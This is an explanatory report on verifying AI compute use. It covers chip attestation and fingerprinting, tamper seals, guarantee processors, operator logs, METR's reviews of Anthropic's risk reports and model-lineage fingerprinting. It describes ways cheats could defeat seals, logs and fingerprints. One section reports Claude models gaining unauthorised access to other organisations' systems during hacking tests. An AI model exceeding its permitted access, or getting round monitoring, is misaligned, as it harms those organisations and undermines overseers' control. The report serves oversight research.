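The makers are open about which of these problems they tried to solve. Nertney and Mandakolathur list software attacks, "basic physical attacks" and the replaying of old data among the threats that Nvidia's design covers. They exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service, such as an operator cutting off a customer's network or power. Excluding denial of service is reasonable for a hospital, because a power cut reveals no patient records, but a verifier may face an owner who cuts the power to avoid being observed.

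Nvidia's documentation also describes an arrangement for AI labs that run their own dedicated machines, in which the infrastructure owner is the outsider and the lab's software and administrators remain trusted. A verifier who wanted to know what the lab was training could not assume those administrators were trustworthy.

AMD acknowledges in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments* (2025) that published research has shown physical access to a machine can undermine these guarantees. It plans no fix because its feature isn't meant to withstand physical attacks, and Intel takes the same position on its own processors in *TEE.fail* (2025). Nvidia's confidential computing needs an AMD or Intel processor with these features, so their limits also matter for AI chips. However, according to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, the company released protections in December 2025 against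 another problem that required physical access, although that too fell outside its stated limits.

The makers did not promise to protect a chip from its owner, so none of this means they have been careless. A regulator therefore can't assume the feature will provide that protection. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state.

Baker and colleagues are similarly cautious, calling the track record of hardware security features mixed at best. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered during 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these features, and experts told Baker's team that hardware companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Some products have improved, such as iPhones, which are much harder to break into than they were in the early 2010s. But makers often can't fix a hardware flaw after they have sold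 the chip. Replacing 4 million H100s, about as many data-centre chips as Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost some $120 billion at $30,000 each.

Scale is less of an obstacle to attestation than it was. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concluded in April that attestation for AI governance still "requires R&D", partly because Nvidia's version was limited to single-chip jobs. Nvidia's white paper already described protected groups of up to eight Blackwell chips, and its *Confidential AI Solutions* now offers protection for a whole 72-chip rack of the Vera Rubin generation. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips, which would fill more than 220 such racks, so a verifier would still have to combine many separate attestations to account for one training run.

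### Telling chips apart by their small differences

A verifier can identify a chip by its physical quirks instead of relying on a stored key. No two chips leave the factory exactly alike, and Tee and Happel turned the tiny differences into a fingerprint. Their program makes many parts of a chip race to read and increase a shared counter, and records the order in which they reach it. The order varies from chip to chip but stays fairly similar when the same chip repeats the race.

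The maker would record each chip's fingerprints in a registry before selling the chip. To prevent the holder from reusing a saved answer, the program takes a random number, called a seed, that changes the race. The maker would record the results for many seeds, and the verifier would later ask for one it has not used before.

Tee and Happel tested this on 24 rented Nvidia H200 chips, running each of two seeds ten times per chip, for 480 runs in all. They registered eight of every ten runs and tried to match the other two to the right chip. A single run identified the chip 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match from two runs raised this to 100% (95% confidence interval 98.5% to 100%). In a smaller test on 8 chips with 16 seeds, different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

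The result is promising, but the test covered only 24 chips. If the true error rate were 1.5%, which the test can't rule out, a check of 10,000 honest chips would produce about 150 false alarms. Tee and Happel expect that larger numbers of chips would need more fingerprints per chip. They also say that tests are still needed to show whether a fingerprint survives transport, restarts and temperature changes over a chip's life.

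Registration would also take time. If a verifier checked each chip daily for five years, the maker would need about 1,800 seeds. At eight runs per seed, as in the test, and 2.9 seconds a run, each chip would spend around 12 hours producing fingerprints before it could leave the factory. Weekly checks would cut this to under two hours.

Timing is a harder problem if the fingerprint replaces the signature in a ping test. The verifier has to subtract the 2.9 seconds that the chip spends on the race, so any uncertainty in that time makes the distance uncertain too. If the running time varied by 1%, or 29 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 2,900 km further away by fibre, which is more than the distance from Singapore to Hainan. The method is also secure only if the holder can't produce the right answer faster, or without the chip. Tee and Happel say that establishing this would probably take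 several rounds of attempts to break the method.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) goes further, treating both the chip and the computer it sits in as untrusted. It examines whether four kinds of measurement reveal how busy a chip is, but its stated aim is to evaluate these signals, not to design an enforcement scheme.

### Enclosures and seals

Another approach is to put the chip in an enclosure that the owner can't open unnoticed. A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that someone has opened it. A tamper-responsive one reacts automatically, for example by erasing the chip's keys or permanently disabling the chip. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that tamper evidence is enough to verify what a chip has done, provided inspectors check the enclosure. A government that wants assurance about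 what a chip will do in future needs a tamper-responsive enclosure, because an owner who has decided to break the agreement openly won't care about leaving marks.

Banks and others that rely on cryptography have used responsive enclosures for decades. Petrie and Aarne found four devices, sold by IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under the American FIPS-140 standard. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although researchers broke an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably compromise even the best.

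An AI chip is harder to enclose than a bank's security module. It can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure's walls. It also breaks down. Meta's Llama 3 training run suffered 466 interruptions in 54 days, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected ones. If technicians have to open enclosures every week, an open one stops being suspicious, and inspectors would get too many innocent alerts, as the medicine registry did. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips in each enclosure so that nobody has to open it after a failure.

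Chip makers have started to build some tamper resistance into their chips. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) describes one such feature, which appears to belong to AMD's Versal line of programmable chips, not to the accelerators that train large models.

Nuclear inspectors have much longer experience with tamper evidence. They put seals on containers and equipment so they can tell on the next visit whether anyone has opened them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verified 27,900 seals in 2021.

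In *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, report defeating all 79 kinds of seal they examined, some of which were in use or under consideration for nuclear security. Expensive seals were not reliably better than cheap ones, although the researchers believed that small, inexpensive changes would greatly improve many of the seals. *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) extended the work to another 198 seals.

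These results are decades old and come from skilled specialists who had the seals in a laboratory. The IAEA has since introduced a seal that inspectors can check on the spot, and by 2010 it required a vulnerability assessment before using any new design, according to *Design Vulnerability Assessments for Safeguards Sealing Systems* (2010). Los Alamos National Laboratory also pointed out that seals are one part of a security programme, which doesn't automatically fail when someone defeats a seal.

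Some seals, like attestation, are now used against a threat they weren't designed for. A domestic seal protects the owner of nuclear material from thieves, but a treaty seal has to guard against the owner. Two of the IAEA's seals were originally American domestic devices. An article published by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, criticised a "disturbing tendency" to take equipment designed for guarding a country's own nuclear material and use it, with little thought, for monitoring treaties.

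### A second processor to watch the first

If AI chips are hard to secure, a verifier could secure something simpler instead, which is the idea behind flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. Each AI chip, or small group of chips, would share a sealed enclosure with a guarantee processor, a small computer that monitors the data and instructions going in and out of the chips. It could, for instance, check how much computation a training run had used and, without revealing the model, sign a statement that the run had stayed below a limit. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), tampering with the enclosure would wipe the key used to sign these statements.

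The arrangement has two advantages over attestation by the AI chip. Rival governments could both examine the guarantee processor, because its design would be public and much simpler than Nvidia's. If somebody found a flaw in it, the owner could replace a small part instead of a $30,000 chip. Baker and colleagues make a similar case for separate verification hardware, along with devices that record network traffic or power use.

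FlexHEGs are still mostly designs. In June 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* called them "conceptual hardware modules", although Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures power. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that one version would take less than two years to design and test and could then be added to existing chips. Building the parts into new AI chips would take longer. Petrie and Aarne calculate that it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer began work for such chips to replace older ones in leading AI development. They wanted deployment at scale by 2027, in time for the big data centres now under construction.

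Even a separate processor could contain a weakness planted by a state that helped design or manufacture it. Attestation has this problem more severely, because its chain of certificates ends with a maker that the verifier has to trust. Baker and colleagues propose that the maker disclose the chip's design, the verifier scan actual chips, and software check that the scanned layout matches the design. Close examination may involve taking a device apart, so the verifier would do this only for a random sample, as an inspector might with the reseller's servers.

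Nobody can yet match a scan of an advanced AI chip to its design. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem, and chipmakers would be reluctant to hand over the designs. A simple guarantee processor with a public design would be a much easier place to start.

### One machine or thousands

Petrie and Aarne argue that this needs to be secure enough that getting round it isn't worthwhile, and they do not claim that any of it would be unbreakable. Hiding a large training run means tampering with thousands of machines, while stealing a model may require breaking into only one.

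The argument depends on how the cost grows. Let F be the cost of working out how to defeat a protection, c the cost of doing it to each machine, and N the number of machines. The total is

F + c × N.

Suppose the fixed cost of defeating the protection, F, is $50 million and a violator needs 5,000 chips. If the additional cost per chip, c, is $10,000, the total is $100 million, two-thirds of the price of the chips at $30,000 each. If c is $100, the total is $50.5 million, and defeating the protection on ten times as many chips would cost only $55 million. A protection holds at scale only if c is high. For Canada's striped banknotes, c was not high once professional counterfeiters had invested in the skills and equipment.

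Software flaws have the lowest c, since the same program works on every machine. Volkswagen's emissions cheating, which Petrie and Aarne cite as an example of corporate deception, involved dozens of employees, but its software ran in millions of cars. Physical tampering takes somebody's time on every machine, so doing it at scale requires more people who might talk.

Scale also helps inspectors, because they can detect a large operation even with seals that usually fail to reveal tampering. Suppose a data centre has tampered with 5,000 of its 100,000 machines, and an inspector who checks a tampered machine notices only one time in ten. Each random check then has a 0.5% chance of exposing the owner (5% × 10%). The chance of at least one detection is about 25% after 60 checks and 95% after 600.

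That calculation assumes that the seal fails by chance, independently on each machine. But the Los Alamos researchers learned how to defeat each type of seal. If an owner has a method that leaves no visible trace, the inspector has no chance of detecting tampering on any machine, and 600 inspections are no better than one. Mixing several kinds of seal, or changing them without notice, would make it less likely that one method worked everywhere. Tee and Happel make the same point about having many fingerprinting programs in reserve.

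The historical support for the argument is thin. Petrie and Aarne cite the Biological Weapons Convention as an agreement that made cheating harder without perfect verification. It is a poor example because the convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after signing it. Nuclear safeguards are a better precedent, but they combine seals with cameras, material accounting and inspections, so their record doesn't show how well seals work alone.

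The most important missing number is the cost per device of defeating the best enclosures. Petrie and Aarne say this is difficult to estimate, and the four top-rated enclosures were designed for equipment that is much smaller and runs much cooler than an AI server. There is also no public figure for how often an inspector would notice tampering with such a server. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and tests in which hired experts try to defeat each proposal. The Los Alamos team showed that such tests need not help cheats, since it published its results on 79 seals but did not circulate the methods.

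## Do usage logs and compute reports hold up when the operator writes them?

Guarantee processors are still mostly designs, so a regulator who wants to know what an AI data centre did last month usually has to read the operator's own records. A developer reports on its training runs and safety measures. A cloud provider, which rents out computing power, keeps records of its customers. A model provider, which lets people use a finished model over the internet, logs their requests and the model's answers. A large company may write all three kinds of record, but the errors in each kind differ because different people gain from them.

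### Who gains from an error

A developer that reports on its own safety measures writes the evidence used to check it, as did the wholesalers who wrote their own provenance records for HIV drugs. It seldom needs to write anything false to mislead, because it also decides what to leave out.

A cloud provider relies on what customers tell it about themselves. A customer barred from using American chips has a strong reason to lie. The provider earns money from the rental, so unless it fears a penalty, it has little reason to check who is behind a plausible company name.

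A model provider usually wants its logs to be right, since it loses money or secrets when people abuse its model. An abusive user would want them to be wrong, but supplies only the questions and the sign-up details. The provider's interest changes if it is investigated itself. For example, a company sued over what its chatbot told a teenager may regret having kept the conversation.

| Record | Who writes it | Who would like it to be wrong |
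|---|---|---|
| Report on training runs and safety | The developer | The developer |
| Customer records | The cloud provider, from what customers tell it | The customer, and sometimes the provider |
| Logs of use | The model provider | The user, or the provider if it is under investigation |

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model has taken more than 10^25 operations (additions and multiplications) to train, or once the developer knows that it will. The developer counts the operations itself. If it doesn't report a model, the Commission can still apply the Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models, but it has to find out about the model first. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover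 or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act's logging duty covers a different group, "high-risk" systems such as those that rank job applicants or assess people for credit. It does not cover ordinary conversations with a chatbot. High-risk systems must record events automatically, and the companies that supply or use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for most of these systems, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it by up to 16 months.

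California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and warn the authorities within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer may redact trade secrets if it describes what kind of material it removed and why, and keeps the original for five years. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

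California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. If a false statement saved a developer $100 million, then by the formula in the first section it would be profitable on average unless the chance of detection exceeded 100/101, or about 99%. Lawsuits and lost customers can cost far more than the fine, so the law probably deters better than this calculation suggests, but the developer bears those costs only if somebody discovers the false statement.

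Cloud providers face legal pressure mainly from the export rules described in the first section. Some of those rules depend on who rents the chips, and the government has to rely on the providers' own customer lists for that information.

### A log that shows later changes

One weakness of any log is that its writer can go back and change it. A tamper-evident log makes such changes visible. It uses a digest, a short number that a computer calculates from a piece of text. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same one. Each entry in the log includes the digest of the entry before it. With shortened digests (real ones usually run to 64 characters), a log might look like this:

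| Entry | Content | Digest of previous entry | Digest of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 March, training run A, 130,000 chip-hours | none | 4f1c |
| 2 | 2 March, training run A, 130,000 chip-hours | 4f1c | 9a07 |
| 3 | 3 March, training run A, 135,000 chip-hours | 9a07 | c3e2 |

Suppose a log records usage in chip-hours (one chip working for one hour), and each entry contains a digest calculated from the previous entry. If the operator changes entry 2 to 90,000 chip-hours in April, its digest is no longer 9a07. Entry 3 still contains 9a07, so anyone who recalculates the digests will see the mismatch. Deleting entry 2 would also break the chain.

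The operator could get round this by recalculating the second entry and every one after it, so the verifier needs to hold a recent digest. If the operator sends the latest digest every Friday, it can't rewrite any entry made before that Friday without the verifier noticing, and the verifier learns nothing about the contents.

The hash chain cannot detect false entries or activity that was never logged. If the operator spent 2 March training a forbidden model and wrote "training run A", the digests would still match. If it wrote no entry at all, there would be no digest to check. An operator could also keep one log for the verifier and another for itself. The chain proves only that the log has not changed since the operator committed to it, which is useful mainly because the operator has to commit before it knows which parts the verifier will check.

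### Adding up the chip-hours

Compute accounting makes omission harder by comparing the log with the capacity of the chips. Take a data centre with 10,000 chips over 30 days. Its capacity is 10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours. The operator declares:

| Use | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Training run A | 4,000,000 |
| Serving users | 2,000,000 |
| Small experiments | 500,000 |
| Repairs and idle time | 400,000 |
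| Total declared | 6,900,000 |
| Unexplained | 300,000 |

Whether 300,000 chip-hours could hide a violation depends on the rule. Suppose it forbids undeclared training runs above 10^25 operations. An Nvidia H100 can do at most about 10^15 operations a second. If training achieves 40% of that, the forbidden run needs about 6.9 million chip-hours. The unexplained chip-hours are about 4% of that, so this data centre passes for the month. But a gap of the same size every month would add up to a forbidden run in about 23 months, and ten such sites working together could complete one in a little over two. The verifier therefore has to add up the gaps over time and across sites.

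The 40% is also an assumption, and the operator knows the true figure better than the verifier does. If its engineers achieved 50%, training run A needed only 3.2 million chip-hours, which frees another 800,000 and brings the hidden time to 1.1 million chip-hours a month. With that much time and the same higher efficiency, the forbidden run would take five months instead of 23. Baker and colleagues list estimating a workload's best achievable efficiency as an unsolved problem.

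The capacity figure is only as accurate as the chip count. 1,000 undeclared chips would add 720,000 chip-hours a month, more than double the gap in the table. The threshold also becomes less useful as algorithms improve, because the same result then takes fewer operations. Scher and Thiergart list this among the main difficulties for any verification of this kind.

### Re-running a random sample

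The verifier can test whether the declared work took place by repeating some of it. For a training run, the procedure would go roughly like this:

1. The operator saves a snapshot of the model at regular intervals and records the code and data it used between each snapshot and the next.
2. It gives the verifier a digest of every snapshot.
3. The verifier picks some of the intervals at random.
4. The operator hands over the code, data and snapshots for those intervals, and the verifier checks them against the digests.
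5. The verifier repeats the training from the first snapshot of each interval and compares the result with the second.

Suppose training run A consists of 1,000 intervals of 4,000 chip-hours each. If 20% of them are falsely reported, a verifier who picks 14 at random has about a 96% chance of including at least one of those (1 − 0.8^14, from the sampling formula in the first section). Repeating 14 intervals takes 56,000 chip-hours, or about 80 chips running for a month. If only 5% are falsely reported, the verifier needs about 60 picks for a similar chance, and about 330 chips to repeat them in a month.

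Neither side can use the other's computers, because the operator is handing over parts of its model and training data. Scher and Thiergart propose housing these chips in a data centre that all parties trust not to leak, which they call "a tall order". Baker and colleagues suggest building small clusters that rival parties can secure jointly, but they also list this as work still to be done.

A successful re-run shows that the operator's code and data lead from one snapshot to the next, but not that the work had any purpose or that an efficient engineer would have needed so many chips for it. Baker and colleagues want tests that detect code and data designed to pass such a check, but nobody has them yet.

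Even an honest repeat of a computation doesn't match the original exactly, because computers round numbers and the rounding depends on the order in which thousands of chips add up their results. The verifier has to tolerate small differences, which gives a cheating operator some room. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to narrow that room for models that answer users. A model usually picks each token (a word or part of one) with the help of a random number. If the provider and the verifier use the same random numbers, an honest repeat picks nearly the same tokens, and frequent mismatches are evidence of a different model or different settings.

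In one test, the method had to distinguish a model from a copy whose numbers were rounded to 4 bits, which is cheaper to run and can be slightly worse. Given 300 tokens from each, it rated the copy as more suspicious more than 999 times in 1,000. This is strong evidence that the method works against a provider that secretly cuts costs, but weaker evidence that it works against a state with years to prepare a substitute. Checking the answers also reveals nothing about chips that were used for other work.

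### Watching the cables and the power supply

To detect work that the operator never declared, the verifier needs a measurement that doesn't pass through the operator's log. Chips that train a model together exchange enormous amounts of data, and a network tap on the cables between them copies this traffic. Baker and colleagues propose using taps that both sides have examined. The verifier would compare the recordings with the declared work under confidentiality. Taps could be added to existing chips, but nobody can yet prove from a whole cluster's traffic that it came only from the declared workload.

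For data centres that are supposed to serve users and not train models, Scher and Thiergart prefer a simpler approach, which is to limit how much data the cables can carry instead of interpreting the traffic. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. This could work because sending answers to users takes much less bandwidth than training a model jointly with other groups. With invented figures, a group producing 10,000 tokens a second at 4 bytes each needs 40 kilobytes a second for its answers, which a link of one megabyte a second carries easily. To help train a model of 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the group might have to send an update of 200 gigabytes, which would take more than two days over the same link.

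The limit needs inspectors on site but no access to the operator's code, and Scher and Thiergart think it requires only minor changes to existing technology. Its margin shrinks as researchers find ways to train with less communication. It also can't stop the operator from training another model elsewhere on the answers.

Power measurement is the least intrusive check. An H100 draws up to 700 watts when busy and perhaps 100 when idle. If the example's 400,000 chip-hours of repairs and idle time are genuine and the chips are busy for the other 6.8 million, they should use about 4.8 million kilowatt-hours in the month. If the "idle" chips were working, the figure would be 5.04 million, or 5% more. A good meter can measure that difference, but a busy chip's draw depends on what it is doing, and a verifier who doesn't know whether the average is 650 or 700 watts can't tell a hidden job from ordinary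 variation.

Power readings are therefore better at showing that a building is busy than at identifying the work it is doing. Scher and Thiergart consider it difficult to classify work by power use when the operator is trying to mislead the verifier. They think it might be feasible if the verifier had temporary access to the operator's code and could record the power use of known jobs. The meters also need protection from the operator, and Baker and colleagues list both suitable sensors and tamper-proof server enclosures among the technologies that still need development.

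They believe that each of these layers could eventually provide meaningful evidence on its own, and that defeating several at once would be much harder for a cheat. They expect that cheats will be able to circumvent the technical layers until there is substantial progress on these problems. They rate evidence from staff, including whistleblowers, as the most readily available.

### Pilots without published error rates

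Some of this equipment now exists in small test versions. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two projects. Amodo is building a system that combines network taps with DiFR on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, and is also working on power analysis and ways to confirm that a computer's memory has been wiped. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site with racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded team controls the test plan there, tries to defeat the mechanisms, and publishes the results, including the negative ones.

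Lucid's arrangement is the more informative of the two because the people trying to break the system also decide what counts as a test. But Amodo's post is the companies' own account, and it includes no detection or false-alarm rates for either project. A rack holds only a small fraction of the chips in a large training run, so success on one rack would not show that the system works at scale.

According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to back work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Amodo lists claims these tools might check, for instance that certain chips only serve users and do no training, or that a company's internal research runs on a model that has passed particular tests. It says it needs companies and governments to decide which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one kind.

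### What Anthropic's public reports left out

The best public evidence about developers' reports comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. In 2026 its staff read confidential versions of several reports by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and published their opinions.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting against their developer's intentions. An appendix describes how the company monitors internal use of its models, with automated reviews after the fact and barriers that block certain actions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because Anthropic's models were not capable enough to do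 such harm, and less because of its safeguards. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The public report left things out, so a reader who had only that version would have overrated the monitoring even if every sentence in it was true. A tamper-evident log would not have helped.

The discrepancy came to light through a review that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted, though it removed nothing. A company with more to hide could have used the veto or never invited METR. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so they were comparing two documents that Anthropic had written. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

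Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reported in October that Anthropic would give METR's researchers the same kind of access to internal systems as its own employees have. The first results appeared in November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This time Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

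METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. It had also kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see from the table that something is missing, which they could not see from an ordinary omission, but they can't check the evidence. California's requirement to describe and justify each redaction also lets readers see that something is missing, although there the developer writes the description.

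Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares the wording of the public and private versions of the August report. Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. "Less than two" and "about two" both correctly describe 1.97, but they give readers different impressions. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), its staff agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

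Private evidence doesn't always change a reviewer's conclusions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in the spring, found that the company had generally presented its evidence clearly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. A review that METR (2026) published in May judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research, and METR's main objection was to the argument.

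### A search that missed some of the logs

Records can also be incomplete by accident. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking abilities. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the logs of what its models had done.

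Anthropic's initial search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. The company noticed them in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident among them, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

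The logs had recorded the fourth incident, but the first search did not cover the transcripts that showed it. The prospect of an outside reader helped to correct this. A verifier who received only the transcripts covered by the first search could have checked every one and still counted three incidents. The second search makes the total much more credible, but it used one of the company's own models to judge the behaviour of others, and that model may overlook the same things.

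### Customers under false names

In the logs of model providers, the false information tends to come from the user. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using its models through false accounts to improve their own. This is a form of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. By Anthropic's count, the three had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

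| Company | Exchanges, by Anthropic's count |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |

In the same month, OpenAI told a US House committee that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its Gemini models.

Anthropic's logs accurately recorded what these accounts asked but misidentified who was asking. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which a busy honest customer could easily match, so checking accounts one at a time might have found nothing odd. The pattern was visible only across accounts. Anthropic said it had traced the campaigns through network addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. Such traces are harder to fake than a name on a sign-up form because users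 leave them unintentionally.

Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion, since it competes with the three companies and supports strict export controls on chips. This doesn't make its counts wrong, and it would run a considerable risk by inventing them. But outsiders can't check the attribution, because Anthropic holds the logs and has published only totals.

Some replies accepted the counts but disputed their importance. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, argued that 150,000 exchanges were too few to make much difference to DeepSeek's models. When the White House made a broader accusation of the same kind in April, the Chinese embassy in Washington objected to what it regarded as unjustified suppression of Chinese companies.

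## Can a developer hide which model its model was built from?

The companies that Anthropic accused of using false accounts would have trained their models on Claude's answers. Developers can build on another model more directly by starting from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which many developers publish for anyone to download. They can train those weights further on their own data (fine-tuning), average them with a second model's (merging), or shrink them by storing each number less precisely (quantisation). The new model then has a lineage, meaning an earlier model from which it descends.

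A developer can easily hide which model its own was built from if people read only its announcements. Hiding it from someone who can query the model or inspect its weights is much harder, although most published tests assume that nobody is trying to defeat them.

### What a developer gains by hiding it

The most obvious reason to hide a base model is its licence. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.5 requires any product with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in revenue to display the model's name prominently, according to BestHub's *Is Cursor’s Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?*. A developer that never mentions Kimi avoids the question of whether it has to display the name.

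Some developers have a reason to hide what their model was built from, because they earn money or prestige for work they are supposed to have done themselves. South Korea, for example, funds companies to build national models "from scratch", so a company that secretly started from a foreign model would be taking the subsidy under false pretences. Other developers may have political reasons. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models, which they may not want to publicise in Washington.

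Hiding a model's lineage also distorts what governments believe about export controls. A model that a Chinese company trained entirely on Chinese chips is evidence that China can manage without American ones. It is much weaker evidence if the company started from weights that someone else trained on American hardware.

The most serious harm from concealing a base model is to safety. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes an organisation that finds a problem in a base model during an audit and then has to track down every product derived from it. If a supplier has concealed its base model, its product stays unrepaired, and the supplier may not know that the warning applies to its product.

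### Declarations

Most evidence of which model a new model was built from is a declaration by its developer, who may name the base model in a model card (a page that describes the model), a licence notice, or the model's files. A missing declaration doesn't show whether the developer trained the model from scratch or hid its base, because it would be missing in both cases.

A signature on a model's weight file shows who released the model but not which model it was built from. If the developer signs a digest of the file, anyone who downloads it can check who released it and recognize an unchanged copy republished by a rival. But one more step of training produces a different digest, so the modified model no longer matches the original.

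A developer's omission can still be discovered by accident. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, released a model called Composer 2 without mentioning Kimi. BestHub reports that a developer debugging Cursor's software came across a model identifier beginning with "kimi-k2p5". Moonshot staff then found that Composer's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, was identical to Kimi's. Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). It later described the training in a paper, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

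The admission established that Cursor had built its model from Kimi, but whether it met the licence terms depends on its users and revenue and on any separate agreement with Moonshot. Cursor said that only about a quarter of the computing power used to make the final model went into the base. By that figure, a report to a regulator that left out Kimi would have understated the total computing power by about a quarter.

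Leftover names and matching components can also mislead. Developers often reuse each other's published code and tokenizers, quite legitimately, while training their own weights.

### Secret prompts with planted answers

A maker can prepare for such disputes by planting a fingerprint in its model before release. It trains the model to give unusual replies to secret prompts, such as answering a certain meaningless question with "marmalade". Later it can put the same prompts to a suspect model, without access to the model's weights or cooperation from its developer. However, the suspect's developer controls the model that would carry the fingerprint.

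Suppose the maker has 20 secret prompts, an unrelated model has a 1% chance of matching each one, and the suspect matches 5. If the matches are independent, the chance of at least 5 is the sum, for k from 5 to 20, of

C(20, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(20 − k),

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of 20. This comes to about 1.4 in a million. A maker that tested a million unrelated models in this way would expect to accuse one or two of them falsely.

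The result depends heavily on the 1%:

| Matches out of 20 | Unrelated model, 1% per prompt | Unrelated model, 10% per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 18% | 88% |
| At least 2 | 1.7% | 61% |
| At least 3 | 0.1% | 32% |
| At least 5 | 0.00014% | 4.3% |

*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) measured the chance that a public model with no fingerprint would give a planted reply, using 1,024 such replies. For most models and prompts it was well below 10%. In a related test with 14 unmarked models of other lineages, about ten prompts were enough to separate marked from unmarked models fairly well. Some fingerprinting methods have much looser rules, such as an older one, described in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025), that counts a single match in eight queries as proof. That rule is reasonable when the planted reply is a random string,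 which no unrelated model would produce. But if unrelated models had a 1% chance of matching on each prompt, the rule would wrongly flag about 8% of them.

Independence is the weaker assumption. Models often learn from the same public text, so a model that matches one prompt is more likely to match the next. Suppose that one unrelated model in 50 learned from much the same data as the maker's model and matches each prompt 30% of the time, while the other 49 match 0.4% of the time. The average chance of matching a prompt is still 1%. But the model with the shared data reaches five matches about three times in four, so an unrelated model picked at random does so about 1.5% of the time, roughly 11,000 times the rate calculated by assuming independence. A maker can reduce the problem by first trying its prompts on many unrelated models, including some trained on similar data.

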